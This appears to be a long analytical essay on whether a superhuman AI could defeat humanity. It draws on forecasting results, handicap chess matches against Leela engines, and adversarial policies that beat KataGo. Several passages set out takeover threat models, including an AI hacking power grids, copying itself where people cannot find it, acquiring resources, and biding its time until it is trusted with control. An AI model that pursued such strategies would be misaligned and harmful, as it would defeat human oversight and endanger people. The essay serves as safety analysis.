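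Barak and Edelman believe that companies, economies and countries behave similarly, because they contain so many people who are hard to predict. A chess engine can sacrifice its queen for a checkmate many moves later because nothing outside the game can interfere before then. A similar real-world plan would depend on thousands of people doing what the planner expected. So they doubt that a conflict leaves much room for superhuman skill, which is one of the three things the argument requires.

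The drawing isn't based on data, so it isn't evidence. The weather shows that horizons like this exist, but not where the horizon lies for a war or an election, or whether humans have already reached it. One commenter proposed a different curve, in which extra intelligence helps most at middle distances, where good predictions are possible but hard to make. If the middle distance in human affairs is a few months or years, a conflict could easily be fought in that time.

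Another commenter pointed out that, unlike the weather, economic output and technology have grown for centuries without settling around an average, so a planner could aim at them over long periods. Barak replied that a simple rule already captures the predictable part of such a trend and that the rest is noise, so a more complicated method would add little. That may be true of the world economy's growth rate, but it is less convincing for technology, where knowing which invention will work is very valuable and no simple rule can predict it.

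### Chief executives, advisers and test scores

Barak and Edelman illustrate the claim with two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser recommends a decision, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how it would improve something people can measure. An AI chief executive follows a long strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company sticks with it to the end, so the company has to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman see little to no evidence that such strategies work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would agree to one.

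This is a good reason to expect companies to buy advisers first. We can't infer much from it about a conflict, because an AI fighting humanity doesn't need a board of directors to approve its plans.

For evidence about humans, they use figures that Dal Bó and colleagues took from the Swedish army's entrance tests. The scores below are averages for men in each occupation, in standard deviations above the mean.

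| Occupation | Test score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1% in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. But the heads of large companies score lower than doctors on tests of cognitive ability, even though they earn three times as much.

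The table is weak support for this. Among chief executives, the average score rises with the size of the company, as you would expect if the ability helps. The ability could also be important even if the average is low. Suppose leadership depends equally on twelve unrelated traits, such as intelligence, energy and charm. A person three standard deviations above the mean on the combination would, on average, be only $3/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. The heads of large companies score almost exactly that. The table also covers only the human range, so it isn't evidence of what a mind far outside that range could do. It does show that people don't choose their leaders mainly for this kind of ability.

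### Systems too complex to design

In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee makes a different version of the complexity objection by using part of the book against them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AIs more than they design them, and that nobody can predict exactly what will result. They compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks their enormous tails. If evolution ran again in similar circumstances, they write, the result would be wildly different, and "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are."

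Lee agrees, and asks why a superhuman AI would be an exception. The same authors guess that it would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing new life forms. But living things are also grown systems. Lee thinks some are too complex for anyone to ever fully understand or control, and he says the same of wars, elections and cultural change. At some point, even the cleverest planner has to experiment. Experiments are slow and often fail, so time and equipment limit progress more than brainpower does.

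Yudkowsky and Soares respond to part of this by arguing that predicting what evolution will produce is harder than making something that works. An engineer can't predict how every swirl of air will move around a wing, but can still build an aircraft that flies by choosing a design that doesn't depend on those details.

The need for experiments is harder to dismiss. An engine can try out millions of positions before it moves because the rules of chess specify exactly what each move does. There are no such rules for a living cell, and cells need time to grow however clever the experimenter is. A superhuman AI would presumably choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but how many fewer is unknown, and the authors themselves call "less than a week" a wild guess.

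### Steering without foresight

Defenders also reply that winning doesn't require seeing far ahead. Like the driver in Yudkowsky's example, Stockfish corrects its course along the way, starting a new search after each of its opponent's moves. At move ten, it usually can't calculate how the game will end.

Constant correction also reduces the effect of chaos. If errors double every two days, a plan that nobody updates for 20 days has errors about a thousand times larger by the end. An actor who checks the situation and adjusts every day faces only one day's growth at a time, about 41%.

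The same applies to plans with many steps. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole plan works only 12% of the time, so Barak and Edelman are right to be suspicious of elaborate plans. If the planner has an equally good second option whenever a step fails, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan 82% of the time. But this assumes that a failure has no consequences. An AI that failed while trying to break into a power grid might not get another chance, because people would then know what it was trying to do.

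Chaos also limits the weaker side's ability to plan. If nobody can see more than a few months ahead, the outcome depends on what each side does within those months, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at this kind of short-term work. One commenter on the essay therefore argued that an AI with no advantage in grand strategy would choose a simple plan that relied on what it did best, such as hacking. Barak and Edelman can answer that people would have AI hackers too, but then humanity's protection would come from having AI helpers that stay loyal rather than from the chaos.

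Chaos adds luck to a conflict, which generally helps the weaker player. It also does more harm to the side that needs a long series of things to go right. An AI that starts with no army or territory has to change a great deal to win, while the people who already control armies and territory mostly have to keep them.

### Long tasks since 2022

The essay describes AI as it was in 2022, four years ago. Barak and Edelman wrote then that reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards, had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. They also gave a reason to expect trouble with long tasks. If each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, an AI gets through 20 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the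 time. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in the real world.

Reinforcement learning has since spread beyond games. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, credits it with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In these fields, a trainer can rerun a program from the start as often as they like, and the same ability to start over helped AlphaZero.

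The usual measure of progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. Cotra (2026) revisits her January forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The record was about five hours when she made the forecast, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a newer model had already reached about 12 hours, though the plausible range ran from 5 to 66.

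In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to the update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of these tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, in about 20 months AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a full working year.

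There are reasons to be careful with such numbers. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the set it used in January, and had estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

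Even taken at face value, the time horizon doesn't measure what Barak and Edelman call long-term planning. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks in the earlier set have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while most jobs involve other people and less clearly defined success. AIs do worse on messier tasks. A week-long programming task with a test at the end is still a short-term goal by Barak and Edelman's definition, so these results mostly confirm their prediction that AI would make an excellent engineer.

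The November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. In one, they had to design new tests of AI ability, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. So far the gap is where Barak and Edelman expected it, but it may not stay there. They also expected reinforcement learning to struggle outside games, and that prediction held for only a few years.

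### AI against the best forecasters

Forecasting competitions come closer to testing the prediction horizon, because entrants predict elections, wars and markets. The benchmark is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of predicting such events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. This happened sooner than expected, since the median superforecaster in a survey published that February expected AI to pass this benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

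Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024, while the AIs kept improving. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving both sides the same questions at the same time. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

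$$100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to yes. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20. This is like giving 57% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 70%. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the latest figure at −0.26, or 69.8% against 70%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best humans, now thinks they are close.

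Matching the best human forecasters doesn't show whether there is a ceiling just above them, as the critics' argument would suggest. Scott Alexander takes up that question in the Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He discusses a 2010 study, coauthored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6% on sports results and film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that little more is predictable. Alexander answers that sport is an unusually hard case because leagues go to great lengths to keep their games even. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%.

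But his estimates of what that would mean are surprisingly modest. For an event that is going to happen and that a prediction market puts at 50%, he estimates by three rough methods that the best possible AI would put it at 54%, 56% or 62%. The highest figure assumes that top human forecasters are as far from perfect as top human chess players are, so even a lead as large as the one engines have in chess might raise the forecast from 50% to only 62%. These numbers are guesswork, but they are the best support available for Barak and Edelman's horizon. Small advantages can still add up over many decisions, and an AI in a conflict could also act to make its predictions come true.

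To do that, it would need to predict what would happen if it took a certain action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AIs did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters at this. Such forecasts are hard to check, since nobody can rerun an election to see what the other result would have led to. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on.

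## Whether greater resources can outweigh greater skill

Even an AI that forecast events very well would need some means of acting on its forecasts. In chess, both players start with the same 16 pieces. At the start of a real conflict, an AI might control little more than the computers it runs on, while people controlled the power stations, factories and armies. According to line 6 of the argument, a large enough lead in skill would still decide the outcome. Chess players can test a claim like this with piece odds, a handicap in which the stronger player starts without a piece such as a knight, rook or queen.

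Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's fight against a superhuman AI to an amateur's chess game against a grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing the details of such a fight, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". In 2023 the blogger titotal replied using piece odds, pointing out that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, and even Stockfish. titotal argued that if people discovered a hostile AI early, it might be far more intelligent while they had far more resources, and that it was not obvious the AI would win.

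### A casual player against Stockfish

titotal is rated about 1100 and Stockfish 14 about 3549, the gap behind the figure of 1 in 1.3 million. titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side on the free chess site Lichess and played against its strongest setting, which let the engine think for one second a move.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | Usual value in pawns | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
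| Queen | 9 | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | 6 | Won about half |
| Rook | 5 | Won about 2%, with the first win after some 50 games |
| Knight | 3 | Lost every game |

A player who scores 90% is normally rated about 380 points above the opponent. Taken literally, this means that losing the queen lowered Stockfish's effective rating by about 2,800 points, turning its 2,449-point lead into a deficit of about 380.

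titotal's method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual values, a full army is worth 39 pawns and an army without its queen is worth 30. An even trade takes the same amount from both sides, so after the players have traded off $x$ points each, the ratio between the armies is

$$\frac{39 - x}{30 - x}$$

When an engine plays without its queen, its opponent starts with 39 points of material to the engine's 30, a ratio of 1.3. Once all the bishops and knights have been traded, the count is 27 to 18, or 1.5. If the rooks go too, it is 17 to 8, or more than 2. The lead is nine points throughout, but the engine has less and less material to defend with. Trades also simplify the game, which leaves the engine less room to use its skill, because it needs pieces to set traps.

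The rook results look odd, since a rook is supposed to be worth almost as much as two bishops. titotal attributes them to the rook starting in the corner and usually joining the game late. Until it joined, the human was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and most of the advantage had usually gone by the time the extra rook could help. In one game, titotal was still ahead by a pawn and had a rook against a knight. titotal spotted a trap that threatened the rook and moved the rook to avoid it, but then lost the rook to a knight check followed by a double attack from a bishop. A real army that takes months to mobilize could also arrive after most of its side's advantage has gone.

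Extra pieces also help only a player who can hold on to them. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father, even when the father played without his queen. Kaufman, the grandmaster who proposed the 25% correction to engine ratings, estimates that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is a strong master and about 600 when that player is rated 1800. For a typical eight-year-old, it may make up for only 50, because young children keep giving pieces away.

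One reader of titotal's post thought humanity was more like the child. He imagined a version of Stockfish whose processor slows down whenever its main pieces leave a small area of the board. He argued that governments and companies have a similar weakness because their leaders spend much of their effort holding coalitions together and fending off rivals. He expected that an AI with a coherent plan would have a very good chance against them, even if it were only slightly smarter than people.

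titotal conceded a good deal of this. Outnumbered generals have often won battles, so people would need far more than a 30% advantage, and opportunities for secrecy, new technology and betrayal would all favor the more intelligent side. But the imbalance could also be far larger than 30%, with all the world's armies against an AI that still relied on people for its electricity. titotal's conclusion was a modest one. At some level of imbalance, the task becomes too hard for any intelligence, so victory for the cleverer side isn't obvious.

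### Why Stockfish plays badly without its queen

Stockfish isn't designed for such games, which weakens the experiment. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against the perfect replies that minimax assumes, so it chooses the least bad way to lose. That can be a poor way to play against a human.

Suppose a losing engine has two moves. Move A leaves it a 5% chance of winning whatever the human does. Move B leaves it a 2% chance if the human finds the one good reply, and a 50% chance otherwise. Minimax picks A, because its worst case is better. But if the human misses the good reply 30% of the time, B wins

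$$0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 16.4\%$$

of the time, over three times as often as A. B is the better choice against anyone who misses the reply more than about 6% of the time. To choose well, an engine needs to know how often people make each mistake.

A blog post on Lichess uses rock, paper, scissors to explain the difference. If your opponent always throws rock, you can win every round by always throwing paper, but an opponent who notices can beat you with scissors. An engine that plays for human mistakes takes a similar risk.

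### Training an engine to play a piece down

Volunteers from the Leela project began building handicap engines in late 2023. At first they took an ordinary Leela network and turned on a setting called contempt, which makes the search treat the opponent as weaker than the engine. This worked fairly well when the engine played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as the team removed more material. Missing bishops caused particular trouble because the network evaluated positions as if the bishops were still there and did not account for the holes their absence left among the pawns.

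The next improvement was to train networks for particular handicaps, a method the developers describe in a forum discussion with Kaufman, *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They start with a strong Leela network and a second network that has learned from human games to play as people do. The Leela network always plays a piece down against the human-like one. The developers then train a new network on these games, at first about 100,000 and later more than 400,000, where starting from scratch would have taken millions. Because the handicap is always on the same side, the new network learns both how to play without the missing piece and how people play with the extra one.

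In February 2025 the team also changed the search. The longer Leela's ordinary search runs, the better the imagined opponent's replies become, until the engine is preparing for an opponent much stronger than any human and discards its traps. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, solved this by freezing the opponent's replies. In each position where the opponent is to move, the search works normally for a fixed number of visits, $N_{\text{limit}}$. From then on it picks the opponent's move $a$ at random with probability

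$$P(a) = \frac{N(a)}{N_{\text{limit}}}$$

where $N(a)$ is the number of those early visits that went to move $a$. Suppose the limit is 40, the value the team used for queen odds at one stage, and ten of the first 40 visits go to a blunder. However clearly a deeper search refutes the blunder, the engine will go on assuming that the opponent plays it one time in four. The search for the engine's own moves continues to improve.

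Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Visits per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, the engine did worse at 20,000 visits than at 800 because the extra search was based on the wrong model of its opponent. With frozen replies, more visits improved its results across the whole range, and Joshi estimates the gain against people online at about 150 rating points.

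An engine that assumes weak replies sometimes blunders when the opponent finds a good one, so the developers now also use the ordinary method for part of each search, as a check. A weaker player can also benefit from seeking out an opponent's mistakes, as the attacks on KataGo show.

Unlike titotal, the handicap engines avoid trades, sometimes by retreating pieces to worse squares. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) argues that this is right against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The engines also tend to keep the position closed, with chains of pawns blocking the board. In one game annotated by the grandmaster Sadler, Leela started without a knight and built a wall of pawns that left the opponent's bishop and knight with almost nothing to do. The opponent still had more material, but the pieces couldn't reach the squares where they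 were needed.

### Results against grandmasters

Time controls matter a great deal in these games. A time control of 3+2 gives each player three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Bullet games give each player a minute or two, blitz games give three to five minutes, rapid games take longer, and classical games last for hours.

| Date | Human player | Engine's handicap | Time control | Human–engine score |
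|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 7–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| July 2025 | Jaan Ehlvest | Queen | 3+0 | 1–3 |
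| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen, in return for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

The first two matches give a rough estimate of how much the specialized network helped, since Navara and Liang had nearly identical ratings. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Navara scored 4.5 points in his six games at 3+2, and nine months later Liang scored 2 in ten. By the Elo formula, the difference between these results corresponds to about 430 rating points, although sixteen games are far too few to measure it well.

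Nakamura was the world number two when he lost 14–2, a result that The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reported. According to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Nakamura won the first game and meant to stop after three, but he lost the next two and kept playing in the hope of a second win. He never got one, and at one point he lost ten games in a row. He still did much better than other elite players, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version without winning once.

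He then switched to rook odds, expecting the larger handicap to make more of a difference. It helped somewhat, but he still lost, with two wins, five draws and seven defeats. His only even result was in a bullet match at queen odds.

Other bullet games show how good that result was. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a discussion with Blass (2025), Kaufman counted the engine's games at queen odds against people with bullet ratings over 3000 on Lichess, where ratings run well above the usual scale. With one minute each and no added time, the engine won 338, drew 50 and lost 58. Ehlvest's match was slower, at three minutes each. He was 63 and had been the world number five about 35 years earlier. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, a thread by Restrepo (2025), includes his explanation that he had moved faster than he needed to.

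The engines have played over a million games on Lichess, but their overall results may overstate their strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results for handicaps as large as a queen and both rooks, suggests two reasons. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder challenge, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. The engine also moves quickly, so its opponents tend to speed up and play worse than they would against a human. The matches avoid the first problem but not the second.

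### Thinking time

Christopher Whittington, who has programmed chess engines since 1980, considers fast games weak evidence. In a debate with Kaufman in *Queen for Knight challenge*, Whittington (2026) complained that silly errors are far too easy to make in bullet and blitz, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agreed that longer games were more interesting, but said that titled players rarely agree to play them for a small prize and that secret help from an engine is harder to detect in them. He expected the engines to perform several hundred rating points lower at long time controls.

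In November 2025 a club in Jerusalem held a tournament in which people played against the engine Leela. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. The humans competed for prize money and mostly used real boards. Leela ran on Kaufman's home computers, played up to 12 games at once and moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that at rook odds the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Its performance rating, the rating its results correspond to, was 2321. Many of its opponents were teenagers who were improving quickly and were probably stronger than their ratings.

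Before engines like this existed, people would have expected a master to win a slow game with an extra rook. In Jerusalem, winning took near-perfect play. Every human winner had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's, while some players lost with accuracies of 90% to 92%. The losers made few obvious blunders. They usually made one mistake in a complicated position and then lost the rest of their advantage through smaller errors.

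But the engine was much stronger in blitz. In 2025 it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 at rook odds against members of the world's top 50, mostly at 3+2. Its performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Kaufman says the usual estimate is that people play about 500 points better in classical games than in blitz, so thinking time seems to be worth even more in handicap games.

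The human with an extra rook already has a winning position and mainly needs to avoid mistakes, which is easier with more time. The engine gains less from extra time because it cannot find a winning plan where none exists. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, concludes that if a player can beat the engine at knight odds in a long game, there must be some shorter time control at which the match would be fair. Kaufman guessed that this would be 10+5 for Nakamura at knight odds.

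Against Benjamin, the engine thought for about a second per move, while he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. Benjamin won the first two games. After the first day, the team let the engine examine 30,000 positions a move instead of 20,000, and it won one game and lost none after that, though this could easily be luck. People benefit most from having plenty of time while the engine has little, but they can't count on that in a conflict with an AI that thinks faster than they do.

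A little more time helped the human players in the 2026 challenge. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games at queen-for-knight odds, in which the engine starts without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly at 3+0 (three minutes per player, with no time added per move). Kaufman then added one second per move, and the engine's performance rating fell by more than a hundred points, partly because the players had also gained experience. Beating the engine took over 70 moves on average, so the added second gave the human more than a minute of extra time in a typical win.

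Xiong was the only player to succeed, after losing more than he won on his first day. He said that many bullet games against the queen-odds engine had been good practice. The next best player, Felix Xie, an international master (one title below grandmaster), scored 25–32. People in a conflict with AI might not be able to lose, learn from their losses and try again, as Xiong could.

### A limit that kept moving

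titotal was right that some handicap is too large for any given lead in skill. But the results with Stockfish put that limit in the wrong place. titotal won nine games out of ten at queen odds, while by March 2026, according to Kaufman, most players below the strength of a FIDE master (a title for players rated around 2300) couldn't win even a blitz match against the specialized engine. The comparison isn't exact, because titotal wasn't playing blitz, but nobody would now expect a casual player to win nine games out of ten against that engine.

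Experts made a similar mistake. In *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev*, Kaufman recalls that most people on a forum for chess programmers had concluded about ten years earlier that no engine could ever beat every human in rapid games at knight odds. As he remembers it, engines of that period could barely give a knight to a player rated 2100 in classical chess. After Jerusalem, he put the rating at which a human would break even at about 2600.

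Estimates based on ratings were no more accurate. Kaufman valued a pawn at about 200 rating points. By that measure, starting without a queen, worth nine pawns, would reduce an engine rated 3500 to 1700, and any grandmaster should beat it easily. But in March 2025 he estimated that an engine giving queen odds in blitz would be an even match for a player rated between 2300 and 2400.

This supports the defenders' case in one respect. People estimated how large an advantage would be safe by watching engines not designed to play from behind, and their estimates were much too optimistic. People could easily make the same mistake with AI if they judged a safe advantage by how today's systems perform at a disadvantage.

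The engines' success in handicap games didn't come entirely from being better at chess. Leela was already superhuman in 2023, but it still needed special networks, a different search and hundreds of thousands of practice games from the exact starting position. An AI in conflict with humanity would know a lot about how people behave, but it couldn't practice the conflict hundreds of thousands of times against realistic opponents. One could reply that a more general intelligence would need less practice, since it could work out for itself that it should play for human mistakes. The handicap games can't settle this, because people came up with that idea for the chess engines.

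There is still a limit to how much missing material an engine's skill can overcome. Kaufman puts the break-even rating for rook odds in classical chess at about 2400, so most grandmasters should win such a match. The world's best players should still be favorites at knight odds. At queen odds, a human can win with much less time. Kaufman, who was then 78, generally beat the queen-odds engine in rapid games, though he generally lost to it in blitz. He wrote that losses at queen odds usually involve a fairly obvious blunder. In test games at 3+1 in March 2026, the international master Kacper Drozdowski convincingly beat the engine when it gave up both knights.

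### From chess pieces to power stations

The skill gap that a piece can offset varies even within chess, so these results don't give a fixed exchange rate between resources and intelligence. A knight may offset 50 rating points for a child and 1,000 for a master. A rook is worth five pawns in the endgame, but Kaufman's handicap results suggest about four at the start of the game, not much more than the three he gives a knight. A rook is also worth much more in a classical game than in blitz, and an extra queen was decisive against Stockfish but not against Leela. The value of an army or a power grid in a conflict with an AI would likewise depend on who controlled it, how much time they had and what kind of AI they faced.

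A chess player controls all of their pieces, but humanity's resources belong to governments, companies and individuals who may not agree that there is a conflict, let alone agree on what to do about it. An extra queen might not be enough for a player who could not move half of their pieces.

Resources can also change sides. When a chess player captures a rook, the gap between the armies changes by five points, but if the rook joined the other army, the gap would change by ten. A player who is a queen behind, with 30 points to the opponent's 39, would draw level by winning over 4.5 points of material. An AI that stole money, took over computers or persuaded people to work for it would gain in this way.

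Other differences favor people. In chess, the opponent's pieces can't attack the computer running Stockfish. In a real conflict, an AI's data centers and power supplies could be attacked, and people would run most of them in the early stages. titotal remarked that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm. If cutting the power would stop the AI, people have an advantage that no number of extra queens can represent, but they lose much of it if the AI has already copied itself to computers they can't find. A small change in circumstances could therefore greatly change which side has the advantage, and a fixed exchange rate between skill and resources can't account for that.

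In a handicap game, the players also agree on the missing pieces before the first move. An AI planning to fight might be able to wait while people who found it useful gave it money, equipment and control of important systems. The size of its handicap would then depend on when the conflict began, and titotal's argument applies mainly to an AI that people catch early.

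## Whether a superhuman player has weaknesses that a weaker one can use

Even without extra pieces, a weaker player might beat an engine by finding a kind of position it plays badly and steering the game there. A high rating can't rule this out, because it comes from games against opponents who were trying to play well rather than looking for such weaknesses. Self-play gives some reason to doubt that serious weaknesses survive, because the engine has had millions of games in which to exploit its own mistakes.

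*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how Tony Wang and colleagues tested the Go engine KataGo for exploitable weaknesses by training a second program to beat it.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

Researchers call such a program an adversarial policy. It is trained only to beat one opponent by finding its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo so that it learned nothing from the games. Their attacking program started with random settings and played KataGo repeatedly. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

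The attacker also searched differently. KataGo's search treats the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would. Whenever it was KataGo's turn in the attacker's search, the attacker instead gave the position to KataGo's network and drew a move from those the network favored. Anyone who has downloaded KataGo can do this without inside knowledge of the network.

A program that plays at random would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weaker version from KataGo's published training history. They moved to a stronger version each time the attacker was winning often enough. Once the attacker could beat the newest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

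The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search and was about as strong as a weak professional. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used for computer Go, KataGo got no points for areas where the attacker still had a few stray stones. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed instead, and the attacker then passed and won. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

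This looks like a technicality, although KataGo had trained on those rules. The researchers blocked the trick by adding code that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games of a new test. They then trained another attacker against the patched version, and it found a much more serious flaw.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones, each trying to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker wins by capturing one very large group that forms a closed loop, which is why the researchers call its method the cyclic attack.

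In one typical game, the attacker's opening moves were so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker started a small group that soon looked dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it at leisure. KataGo's stones surrounded this group in a closed loop, and from move 74 onward the attacker slowly surrounded the loop from the outside. For more than a hundred moves KataGo could easily have saved its stones, and somebody who had been playing Go for a few months might have found the right moves. KataGo didn't play them, and after move 189 it could no longer save the stones.

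In most such games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until near the end, often until one move before it lost the loop of stones.

The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman at about 128. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 when it used ten million, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker used 600 visits per move, and its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

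Searching more positions clearly helps KataGo, but not enough to remove the weakness. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, went back to the last move that could have saved each game, and let it search a billion positions. It still chose a losing move in all five.

Another experiment shows that the loop itself is the problem. In a position from a real game, the researchers changed the color of a single stone so that the loop no longer closed. The change altered the true score by at most one point and left the best moves the same, but KataGo's evaluation shifted greatly.

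KataGo's creator, David Wu, discussed the likely cause in a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*. A group in Go is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Some apparent eyes are false, and players usually identify them by checking the four points diagonal to the eye. If the opponent holds two of those points, the eye is false. This rule of thumb works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that forms a loop. Wu thinks the network has learned similar shortcuts and applies them where they don't work because loops rarely occur in self-play. He adds that nobody is entirely sure.

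If that is right, self-play is a poor way to find the flaw, because two players that misjudge loops in the same way have no reason to build one.

### Strength that goes in a circle

The attacker plays Go poorly against people, even though it beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it online, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

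Elo ratings can't describe this. Call the ratings of the attacker, KataGo and the novice $R_A$, $R_K$ and $R_N$. Whatever the three numbers are,

$$(R_A - R_K) + (R_K - R_N) + (R_N - R_A) = 0$$

The ratings can predict all three results correctly only if every bracket is positive, but three positive numbers can't add up to zero. More games would not help, because one number can't capture a player's strength.

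The error can be large. Winning 97.3% of games corresponds to a rating lead of about 620 points. The researchers rated KataGo at roughly 4500 with only 512 visits, on a scale where the best human had 3845. The attacker's results against KataGo would therefore give it a rating of at least 5120. At that rating, the best human would be expected to score less than 1 point in 1,500 games against it.

Ratings normally work because most players win in the same way, by finding good moves. Some theorists had argued that circles of this kind should become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. That may still be true of players who are trying to play well, but it doesn't hold for one who is looking for a flaw in the opponent. Line 3 of the argument, that a far better player almost always wins, therefore needs a qualification. KataGo is far better than any human at ordinary Go, but it still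 lost to an opponent that exploited a flaw in its play.

Years of use did not reveal the full danger either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals studied with it. Wu had already seen several Go programs misjudge loops, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these flaws before.

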